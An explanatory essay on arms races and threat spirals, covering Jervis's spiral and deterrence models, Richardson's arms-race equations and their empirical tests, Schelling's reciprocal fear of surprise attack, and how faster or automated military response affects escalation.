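# Arms races, threat spirals and the speed of decision: from Richardson's equations to automated response

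## What a threat spiral is and where speed enters it

States that fear an attack build weapons, put forces on alert or look for allies. Any of these steps can frighten a neighbour that had no plan to attack. In a threat spiral, each side sees the other's defensive moves as threats and responds with stronger moves of its own. Political scientists have long disagreed about how many wars begin this way. They now also disagree about the role of speed, because sensors and software let a state respond to a rival within minutes, sometimes with no person deciding at that moment.

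The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses "spiral" for any conflict that reinforces itself, which is broader than a threat spiral. Two states that want the same province can retaliate more and more harshly even when they understand each other's aims. A threat spiral requires fear, and usually a mistake about the other side's aims.

### Two clocks

An arms race is a slow form of competition. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines it as a competitive growth of armaments in peacetime between two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The growth must be a reaction to a rival, so Huntington excludes the US Navy's expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other power's fleet. His list of 13 races runs from three years (France and Germany on land, 1911–14) to 26 years (France and England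 at sea, 1840–66), with the Soviet-American nuclear race still open when he wrote. Procurement is no quicker today. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in July 2026 that major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Even the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes allows five years.

When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's article in 1987, its editors calculated that the races ending in war had lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out about 20. This is only weak evidence that fast races are more dangerous. All five races that ended in war ended in one of the two world wars, so they are closer to two cases than to five. They may also have been shorter simply because war interrupted them, whatever caused the war.

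Crisis escalation is a rise in the severity of hostile acts during a single confrontation, and it takes minutes, days or weeks. In *Back to the Brink*, the Dutch research institute HCSS counted more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of them without violence. Most of what follows a frightening act therefore depends on choice or luck. According to HCSS, escalation happens when one state believes another's behaviour has crossed a threshold, and the two may disagree about where that threshold lies.

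Software that saves ten minutes in a command post has no direct effect on a 12-year procurement cycle, but the weapons that states buy over years determine how many minutes their leaders will have in a crisis.

### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma, the problem behind threat spirals, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to see to their own safety. They gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* points out that alerts and alliances, as well as weapons, can start this circle, so it can develop as slowly as weapons are built or as quickly as forces go on alert.

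Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard definition of this dilemma: many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security reduce the security of others. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

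The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence. Jervis split this into two questions, which happen to match the two clocks. The first, about money, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of the rival's offensive forces. If it takes less, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, so successive build-ups shrink and arms settle at some level. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races express this idea exactly. The second question, about timing, is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces that already exist.

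### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis also contrasted two accounts of how a state's policy towards a rival goes wrong. In the spiral model, two states that could settle their differences each mistake the other for a menace. Both rely on threats to keep the peace, which confirm the other's fears and worsen the dispute. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates other states' will to fight. It mistakes their compromises for weakness and keeps pushing until it provokes a war.

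MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching memo *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* restates the contrast in terms of sticks and carrots. In the spiral model, a state wrongly expects punishment to improve the other's behaviour. The deterrence model requires two errors. One state wrongly expects a concession to improve matters, and the other then wrongly dismisses the first state's later threats as bluff.

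*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives an example from the Korean War. In 1950 American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders still saw nothing alarming in their own advance and attributed the intervention to unremitting Chinese hostility.

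Someone who believes the spiral model sees the advance as the provocation, and would have stopped short of the river or tried to reassure China. Someone who believes the deterrence model sees the intervention as aggression that a firmer warning might have prevented, and worries that a halt would have invited further demands. They agree about the troop movements but make different guesses about what Chinese leaders wanted.

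Jervis thought that throughout the argument the two camps disagree less about how states behave than about the intentions of the particular state in front of them. The MIT memo therefore concludes that threats and punishments are safest against a state that is an aggressor and knows it. On balance, Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, which favours the spiral model. But he warned that what looks like a spiral may be a conflict that already existed. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The escalating moves mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. Anyone who wants to blame a war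 on fast reactions first has to answer the objection that the conflict was already there.

### When striking first looks attractive

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Without it, states have a reason to pre-empt, that is, to strike first because they believe the other side is about to. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it fears that the balance of power will be worse for it in a few years. Scholars still disagree about how much each motive contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914.

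In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis described crisis instability as an extreme and fast-acting example of the security dilemma. He also criticized the usual measure of it, which compares the result of striking first with the result of striking second, because it leaves out how leaders value a future without war.

Some simple algebra shows why the omission matters. Let F be the worth of striking first, S the worth of taking the first blow, P the worth of continued peace, and p the chance that the rival attacks if one waits. Striking beats waiting when

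F > pS + (1 − p)P

which, as long as peace is better than taking the first blow, rearranges to

p > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −80 and being struck first −100. Leaders who used these invented numbers would strike once they put the chance of being attacked above 80%. If striking first helped less and was worth −95, the threshold would rise to 95%. If striking first was still worth −80 but the leaders expected a bleak peace worth −30, the threshold would fall to about 71%, even though the weapons were the same.

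Faster weapons and faster warning affect F, S and the estimate of p, while politics affects both P and p. Real leaders also don't follow the formula exactly. Jervis drew on psychological experiments in which people gamble to avoid a certain loss, even at poor odds. A leader who sees disaster as nearly certain might therefore strike even when the formula favors restraint.

### The steps of a response

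Between a hostile act, or something that resembles one, and the answer to it lie five steps. Software can enter at any of them.

| Step | What happens | With decision support | With an automated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor or analyst picks up a change | Faster | A machine does it |
| Interpret | Someone judges what it is and what it means | Faster on what it is, little help on why | A machine matches it to a rule or pattern |
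| Decide | A leader or commander chooses an answer | A person still chooses, with options sorted in advance | Little or no human choice at that moment |
| Order | The choice travels to the forces | Mostly unchanged | Immediate, or no longer needed |
| Act | The forces carry it out | Unchanged | A machine may carry it out |

Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person still decides. It shortens detection, interpretation and some of the preparation for a decision. An automated response is a military action that a machine selects or carries out with little or no human decision at that moment. People make their choice earlier, when they write the rule and switch the system on, and they cannot know then what the crisis will be about.

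Actual systems mix these. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on machine learning and nuclear risk, describes two Cold War systems that were automated to different degrees. In the American system, a person had to activate the Emergency Action Message, and only then did the launch order go out automatically to commanders in the field. The Soviet Perimeter system automated earlier steps as well. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send the order by communication rockets. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

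Response lag is the time between one side's act and the other side's answer. Decision time is the time leaders have, or believe they have, before they must choose. The two need not rise and fall together. Suppose an answer must take effect within 30 minutes of the first signal. Detection and interpretation take 12 minutes, ordering and acting take 8, and leaders have 10 left to decide. Software that cuts detection and interpretation to 4 minutes gives leaders 18. They may spend the extra time checking the report, or they may answer 8 minutes sooner. A rival with faster missiles can shorten the 30-minute limit and take the gain away.

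Interpretation is the hardest step to speed up safely. Satellites can show tanks moving towards a border but not why they are moving. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous. Getting more data sooner may therefore only reinforce their first guess.

Using a machine adds the hazard of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes this bias as worst early in a technology's life, when users overestimate the system and stop looking for errors. Later, users can come to distrust a system that has become reliable. Because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated ones, and its operators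 might discover a flaw only in a crisis.

### Three views of speed

One view is that speed worsens the spiral, because a quick response leaves less time to discover that a threat was a precaution or a mistake. Another is that political choice matters far more than speed, because states fight over aims they held before the crisis began. A third is that the effect depends on what a military automates. Machines that find facts sooner can give people more time to decide, but people lose that time if a machine responds for them.

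The split between the first two is old. Janice Gross Stein (2023) notes that "escalation management" can mean putting circuit breakers into a mechanical, sometimes accidental process, or a deliberate strategy by people who know what they are doing. Jervis leaned towards political explanations. He found it hard to name a war in which both sides, immediately after it started, would have preferred to return to the peace they had just left. He ranked both aggression and long-run spirals of fear above crisis instability as causes of war, though he did not dismiss it.

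The third view is the most recent and has the least evidence behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* ties the danger to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It argues that states that trust their second-strike capability have less reason to automate in risky ways. This prediction is plausible, but the article acknowledges that evidence about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems is nascent at best.

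Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Does a shorter response lag make an arms race run away, or does the outcome depend on how strongly each side reacts?
- Do leaders judge worse when they believe time is short?
- Have fast reactions started wars that slower ones would have avoided?
- When warning systems have raised false alarms, what stopped them, and how many minutes did that take?
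- Do automated systems that face each other escalate in ways their owners did not intend?
- When a machine saves time, do leaders use it to think or to act sooner?

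## Richardson's equations for an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and a Quaker, known in his lifetime mainly for his work on forecasting the weather by calculation. He drove an ambulance in France during the First World War and continued his research there. During a battle in 1917 he sent his weather manuscript to the rear, and he got it back months later from under a heap of coal (Gleditsch 2020, *Lewis Fry Richardson*). He also began to describe the causes of war in equations, which he published in 1919 as *The Mathematical Psychology of War*.

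In the 1920s Richardson moved from meteorology to psychology, perhaps because another great war seemed unlikely after the First World War. When war began to look likely again in the 1930s, he spent almost all his research time on war and peace, while earning his living as a teacher at Paisley Technical College in Scotland. He self-published his long study of arms races, *Arms and Insecurity*, on microfilm in the late 1940s. No publisher issued it until 1960, seven years after he died.

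The idea behind the equations was common after 1918. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war, because arms on one side make arms on the other necessary. Richardson cited him and set out to specify the conditions under which this would happen.

### The two equations

Call the two countries A and B, and let x and y be their levels of arms. Richardson wrote:

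dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two levels change. If x and y stand for yearly military spending in billions of pounds, the terms have these meanings and units:

| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | Yearly military spending of A and of B | £ billion a year |
| dx/dt, dy/dt | How fast that spending is rising or falling | £ billion a year, per year |
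| k, l | Reaction coefficients: how strongly A responds to B's arms, and B to A's | Per year |
| a, b | Restraint coefficients: how strongly each side's own burden holds it back | Per year |
| g, h | Grievance: the constant push to arm whatever the rival has | £ billion a year, per year |

If k is 0.2 per year and B spends £30 billion, fear of B raises A's annual budget by £6 billion each year. If a is 0.4 per year and A also spends £30 billion, the burden of that spending lowers A's annual budget by £12 billion each year. Grievance adds a fixed amount each year, which is positive when a country is dissatisfied with the state of things and negative when it is content.

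In both equations, each side responds immediately to the other's current level of arms. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to this response.

Richardson also left the variables and coefficients open to interpretation. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that x and y could be budgets, warships, the accuracy of missiles or hostility. The restraint coefficients could reflect fatigue, as Richardson thought, but could equally reflect bureaucratic inertia or how quickly a country moves towards a force level it has already chosen. This made the equations easy to apply almost anywhere and hard to prove wrong.

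### When arms settle and when they run away

Arms hold steady when neither side is changing its level, so set both speeds to zero:

0 = ky − ax + g

0 = lx − by + h

The first line gives x = (ky + g)/a. Put that into the second, collect the terms in y, and then do the same for x. The result is one pair of levels, the equilibrium:

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

An equilibrium is no use if the countries drift away from it. To see whether they do, let X and Y be the distances of x and y from these levels. The grievance terms cancel, which leaves

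dX/dt = kY − aX

dY/dt = lX − bY

Solutions of such a pair grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a root of

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both roots are real numbers. They add up to −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and a disturbance grows exponentially. Arms-race stability therefore requires

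ab > kl

The products appear because a change in one country's budget affects the other's, which in turn affects the first's. Suppose B permanently adds £1 billion to its budget. Once A has fully adjusted, it has added k/a billion. B then responds by adding l/b times A's increase, or kl/ab billion. If kl/ab is below one, each round is smaller than the last. This condition is the exact form of Jervis's question about dollars of offence and defence. It also means that one very nervous country cannot cause a runaway race if its neighbour is calm enough.

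The two cases below use invented numbers. In both, each country starts at £30 billion, the restraint coefficients are 0.4 and the grievances are 10. Only the reaction coefficients differ.

| | Mild reactions (k = l = 0.2) | Strong reactions (k = l = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ab against kl | 0.16 > 0.04: stable | 0.16 < 0.25: runaway |
| Equilibrium | £50 billion | −£100 billion |
| Each side's budget after 5 years | £43 billion | £114 billion |
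| After 10 years | £47 billion | £253 billion |
| After 20 years | £50 billion | £861 billion |

If the countries react mildly to each other, each one's arms budget approaches £50 billion and levels off, though they remain hostile. With strong reactions, the only balance point is at a negative level of arms, and the budgets move away from it at a growing pace. No country could sustain that for long. Richardson suggested that exponential growth could lead to war, and Smith remarks that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy, but the equations include neither outcome.

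A third country can upset a balance that holds between each pair. With restraint still at 0.4, and every country reacting to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.25, any two countries alone are stable. Adding the third makes the race unstable, because each country then faces two rivals and its total reaction, 0.5, exceeds its restraint. Richardson treated an alliance as setting the reaction coefficients between the allies to zero, and if two of these three countries ally, stability returns. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proved in general that alliances of this kind cannot destabilise a stable race. He conceded that outsiders may well react more strongly to countries that have joined forces, which the proof leaves out.

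### What grievance does

The grievances g and h do not appear in the stability condition ab > kl. In the stable case above, doubling both grievances from 10 to 20 moves the equilibrium from £50 billion to £100 billion, but the countries approach it at the same rate. In the runaway case, spending still grows without limit after the grievances are doubled.

If the reactions stay strong but both countries are content, with g and h at −10, there is an unstable equilibrium at £100 billion each. If both start at £110 billion, they keep arming and reach £174 billion each after 20 years, although neither has any quarrel with the other. They disarm if both start at £90 billion, reaching zero in about 23 years. In an unstable system, then, whether arms rise or fall depends on both grievance and the starting level.

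Richardson concluded from this, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions, g or h, is really defensiveness, k or l. This distinction is close to Jervis's contrast between the spiral and deterrence models. Believers in either model would expect a rival's budget to rise, but those who hold the spiral model would attribute the rise to a large reaction coefficient, and those who hold the deterrence model would attribute it to a large grievance.

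But grievance still matters for peace. If two dissatisfied countries scrapped all their arms on the same day, x and y would be zero, but both countries would start rearming at rates g and h. Disarmament lasts only if grievance is zero on both sides, a condition Richardson called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction".

The political scientist William Caspary objected that the equations measure threat by the absolute size of the rival's forces. The reaction term therefore keeps growing as arms accumulate, while g stays fixed and soon has little effect. Caspary argued that security depends on the size of a country's forces relative to its opponent's. Šiljak built a model on this criticism, in which doubling both sides' forces leaves the push to arm unchanged.

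The objection directly challenges the result about grievance. Suppose two countries are equally armed, and fear and expense depend only on the ratio of their forces. That ratio is one whether they have ten tanks each or ten thousand, so the combined effect of fear and expense is a fixed number, m. Each country's arms then change by m + g a year, where g is its grievance. If expense outweighs fear and m is −5, grievance decides the outcome, because a grievance of 6 produces an endless build-up and a grievance of 4 produces disarmament. However, the build-up would proceed at a constant rate, and real arms races have sometimes accelerated.

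Richardson himself tried a related change, letting each country respond to the gap between the two arsenals, y − x, which he called rivalry as opposed to fear. The equations are then stable for all positive coefficients. Since arms races do occur, he concluded that rivalry could not fully explain them. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, keep his reaction terms but let hostility change with time and with the level of arms. They show that hostility can by itself make the system unstable if it rises fast enough as arms rise. Richardson's result depends on grievance staying constant, but a neighbour's frightening build-up seems likely to change it.

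### The test on Europe before 1914

Richardson tried the equations on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. These are his figures in millions of pounds, as *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives them, with the countries added up by bloc:

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | All four | Rise on the year before |
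|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | – |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

He simplified by assuming that the two blocs had the same reaction coefficient and the same restraint coefficient, so that k = l and a = b. Adding the two equations then gives one equation for the total:

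d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

Richardson also defined x and y as threat minus cooperation, which gave negative values a meaning. He measured threat by a bloc's military budget and cooperation by its trade with the other bloc, which he treated as constant. If the model is right, a plot of each year's rise in the blocs' total military budget against the average total for the two years should be a straight line with slope k − a. Subtracting the constant trade only shifts this line sideways.

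The points lay very nearly on a straight line. The best line has a slope of about 0.73 per year, meets the horizontal axis, where growth is zero, at about £195 million, and passes within £1 million of all four points. Richardson called the fit "marvelously good". Subtracting £195 million from each year's total leaves roughly 4, 10, 20, 44 and 94 million, so the excess doubled, or slightly more, every year.

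Since the slope is positive, k is greater than a, so the system was unstable by Richardson's condition. He interpreted the £195 million as the military spending that goodwill between the blocs could just have offset. The blocs spent £199 million in 1909 and so, by his account, started the arms race that led to the war.

Richardson's fit is weak evidence for his model, because it rests on four points and a line with two free parameters. Taken literally, it implies that budgets about 2% lower in 1909 would have set Europe on a path to disarmament. The figures also leave out Britain, and with it the naval race with Germany. Adding the blocs together hides the difference in timing between them, which is what most needs explaining. France and Russia raised their spending by £12.5 million between 1909 and 1911, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by £3.2 million. Then in 1913 the German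 and Austrian total jumped by £28.6 million. That may have been a late and sharp reaction, or a decision taken in Berlin for other reasons. The two blocs' combined spending can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it gives only the difference between k and a, not k itself.

### Is it really reaction?

Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different processes produce the same data. If k and l were zero and each country's arms industry and general staff pushed its budget up by a growing amount each year, the combined budget could follow the same curve. Smith adds a third possibility, that both countries are responding to some other country.

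The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and denied that reaction drives arming at all. He wrote in 1990 that research into the histories of individual weapons had shown the action-reaction scheme to be "highly dubious, if not completely false". He thought the self-centred demands of each country's own armaments policy drove its arming. This seems too strong as a general claim. Before the First World War, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, which explicitly tied the size of its fleet to the size of its rivals'. But a country can have such a rule for its battleships and still buy most of its weapons for other reasons.

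The obvious test is to estimate k and l directly from long runs of budget data and look for a clear effect of one country's spending on the other's. This requires many choices that Richardson's theory doesn't settle, such as the length of the time lags, the exchange rate between the currencies and whether to allow for national income. Last year's budget also predicts this year's very well, which leaves little variation for the rival's spending to explain. If the test fails, the theory may be wrong, or the researcher may only have chosen the wrong exchange rate. A researcher can also keep trying combinations of these choices until one shows the expected effect.

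Attempts to estimate Richardson's equations have had poor results. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) report in *Determining Military Expenditures* that even the evidence for a Cold War arms race between the superpowers is ambiguous and depends on how the researcher sets up the equation. Numerous studies of Greece and Turkey have not found a clear arms race either.

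India and Pakistan were the best case. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997, in constant dollars, fitted a fairly stable action-reaction process. After 1997 the relationship seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons might have changed how they react, since a country that can destroy its rival's cities has less need to match its spending on tanks. The earlier fit might also have been partly luck. The political scientist Ido Oren had already shown in 1994 that the apparent race disappears when the analysis is based instead on the level of hostility between the two. Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that studies of the two countries' spending disagreed on whether there was a race.

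Dunne and colleagues also looked for reactions across 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Rivals' spending had a small positive effect on a country's military burden, too small to distinguish from chance. The spending of the wider group of states that affect a country's security, mostly its neighbours, had a clear positive effect when the analysis left out most NATO and Warsaw Pact members. Countries therefore do seem to respond to spending around them, though they may be copying their neighbours' purchases as much as answering a threat. Dunne and colleagues conclude that spending depends on the whole relationship between two hostile powers and on the region around them.

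A good fit proves little, because Richardson's equations can fit both arms spending and casualties without showing how anyone made the decisions behind them. Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms spending with total casualties and found that the equations described the escalation of that war. Their broader hypothesis, that a limited war of this kind is less calculated than a declared one, failed.

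### Do arms races end in war?

Researchers can ask whether arms races are dangerous without knowing what drives them. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races, which he thought were too few for statistics. Two had ended in world wars, and the third was still going on. Later scholars got a larger sample by counting disputes between states instead and asking how many became wars.

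Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, did this for serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's arms spending, took the rate of growth before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates together. The product was meant to be high only if both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

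These startling numbers appeared during the American debate over SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and critics soon attacked them. Miller (2025), in *Simple tests for arms races war*, summarises the main criticisms. Nobody could reproduce the index, and it could register a build-up by only one side as an arms race. Most of the support came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries. He had even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a new dispute that escalated, although the Second World War had been under way for years.

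Paul Diehl recoded the disputes in 1983 with a different index and found 3 wars in 13 cases with a mutual build-up, compared with 9 in 73 without one. The first rate is about twice the second, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance. Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by applying each competing index to each competing list of disputes. She found a positive and significant link with every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Miller has since repeated the exercise on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, counting those with at least 1,000 deaths as wars, but he warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished.

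| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 (one of several tests) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Later estimates are fairly consistent in finding that a dispute that follows an arms race is roughly two to three times as likely to become a war as one that doesn't, but about three-quarters or more of such disputes still end without war. Nor is an arms race necessary for war, since nine in ten wars in Miller's data had no mutual build-up before them.

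The reason for the link between arms races and war is less clear. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It could be spurious because two states that want the same territory have a reason both to arm and to fight, and they might fight as often if neither had armed. Miller favours an indirect link, in which a quarrel, often over territory, comes first, and the arms race then deepens mistrust and strengthens the hardliners on both sides. The counts are consistent with both explanations. They also don't measure how quickly one side responded to the other, so they provide no evidence about response lag.

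### "If they did not stop to think"

In *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson called his equations merely a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In a 1951 letter he called the treatment a caricature, which he justified on the ground that large groups behave more regularly than individuals. In the equations, each side responds to its rival's arms with the same coefficient every year, whatever it learns about the rival and however badly the last round went. A government that stops to think can change the coefficient. It can decide that the other side's new divisions are defensive, offer a treaty, or give in. In the letter, Richardson added a constant for submissiveness on each side, because arms can overawe an enemy as well as provoke it.

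The remark is consistent with careful thought in an arms race that follows the equations. Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of this type in 1975 from the best strategies for a nuclear war. A planner may think hard, arrive at a fixed rule, and then apply it every year, but the equations don't allow for the planner reconsidering that rule.

That makes the equations an odd description of military budgets, which governments reconsider every year. They may better describe a machine that answers incoming fire according to a rule, because nobody reconsiders the rule between one exchange and the next. The machine's designers choose its reaction coefficient. If they choose a low one, or require a human decision above a certain level of force, the machine may be steadier than a frightened commander.

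In Richardson's equations, restraint comes from taxpayers and tired populations, and software has neither. If the restraint coefficients a and b are zero, their product ab is also zero, and any reaction on both sides is enough for a runaway. Šiljak makes the same point about countries, that a race is stable only if every one of them feels the expense and fatigue. Two automated systems that respond to each other would need some substitute for this restraint, such as a cap on the size of the response or a rule that makes each response smaller than the attack. Without one, the exchange would keep growing until a person intervened or the ammunition ran out.

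## The case that speed feeds escalation

Richardson's equations describe countries that respond to each other's weapons. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the research organisation RAND, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked what happens when countries respond to each other's fear. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. The present case against fast and automated forces builds on his argument.

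### Reciprocal fear

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in what he believes is self-defence.

Schelling asked whether this loop could trap two people who calculate correctly. He set the value of peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through accident or irrationality. At 20% on each side, a joint decision to hold back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. At 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The 20% doesn't rise to 30% and then 40%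 as each side considers the other's fear. Either the original danger is enough to justify a strike, or both sides can see that it isn't and ignore the rest of the loop.

A gradual spiral does appear if people act from nerves. When two men each grow more nervous as the other does, and nervousness makes them more likely to shoot, a pair of differential equations much like Richardson's describes the process. People who calculate calmly can produce the same spiral if they depend on fallible warning systems. Requiring stronger evidence before they respond lowers the risk of launching over a false alarm, such as a seagull on the radar, but raises the risk of missing a real attack. A side that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

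Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its own false-alarm risk for every point the other adds. If something raises one side's risk by 1 point, the other side's response brings the first side's total increase to 1.33 points. With a response of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total increase is 5.3 points, and with a response above 1, the rise has no natural stopping point. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two responses is below 1. This is Richardson's condition, kl/ab < 1, applied to false alarms instead of budgets.

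Both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence. But they would struggle to enforce an agreement to do so, because the settings are mostly rules about how long to wait and what to believe, and a rival can't inspect those rules.

### The threshold for striking first

Schelling also gave a test for when fear justifies a strike. It compares the odds of being attacked with the costs of two possible mistakes: attacking a rival who would have stayed quiet, and waiting for one who was about to attack. Count peace as costing nothing. Let c1 be the cost of a war in which one strikes first, and c2 the higher cost of a war in which the rival does. If p is the chance of being attacked, striking is the cheaper choice when

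p > c1/c2

This is the threshold derived earlier, with peace worth zero.

Let c2 be 100. If better weapons let the first striker destroy more of the rival's forces on the ground, c1 might fall from 90 to 60 or 40, and the threshold would fall from 90% to 60% or 40%.

Canavan (2001), working at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, used the same ratio as an index of stability in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*. In his model of two equal missile forces, the ratio fell from about 0.6 with three warheads on each vulnerable missile to about 0.45 with five, when the first-strike cost was 0.33 and the second-strike cost was 0.74. The fall shows how a change in weapons alone can make going first more attractive, though the ratios aren't literal thresholds, because his costs include the damage that a side wanted to do but didn't.

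The time available to check a warning affects p, the probability leaders assign to an attack. Suppose that in a severe crisis they put it at 10%. Their warning system raises an alarm in 90% of real attacks, but also in 10% of cases when no attack is coming. An alarm therefore raises their estimate to 50%. A second, independent check that is equally accurate takes ten minutes. If it also indicates an attack, the estimate rises to 90%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls back to 10%.

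With these invented numbers, the chance of striking by mistake when no attack is coming is as follows:

| Threshold for striking | With time for the second check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 1% | 0% |

Losing ten minutes makes a mistaken strike ten times as likely if leaders have a threshold of 40%. Leaders with a threshold of 60% don't strike on a single alarm, so without the second check they wait and accept the risk of being hit. In this example, lost time causes a war only when the advantage of striking first is already large.

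The rival can do the same calculation. Suppose it has the same 60% threshold and also started with a 10% estimate of the chance of attack. Once it learns that the other side would strike on a single alarm, it has to add the risk of a mistaken strike, which raises its estimate to 19%. An alarm on its own radar would now raise the estimate to 68%, so it too would strike without a second check, even though its own weapons and aims haven't changed.

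### Forces that reward haste

Schelling applied this reasoning to actual forces in "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. In 1914, he wrote, countries prepared for war with the same moves they would have used to start it, so a precaution looked like an attack. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes the chapter at length.

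Some forces also become weaker if they get ready and then wait. Bombers that take off on warning have to head for their targets at once to avoid wasting fuel. If their commanders recall them, they land with tired crews, low fuel and poor coordination, less ready than before the alarm. A missile whose fuel begins to dissipate after loading creates the same problem. In both cases the forces are at their best only briefly, and standing them down leaves them weaker for a time.

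A force that must launch within 15 minutes of a warning may deter an attack, but if the warning is unclear, leaders must either launch and perhaps start a war over a false alarm, or wait and perhaps lose the force. Schelling's remedy was to make weapons harder to destroy, for example by putting them in submarines or hardened silos. Governments can then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait", and a rival who knows this can wait too. Better warning and better protection compete for the same money, so a government that spends on reacting quickly may give up the protection that would let it wait.

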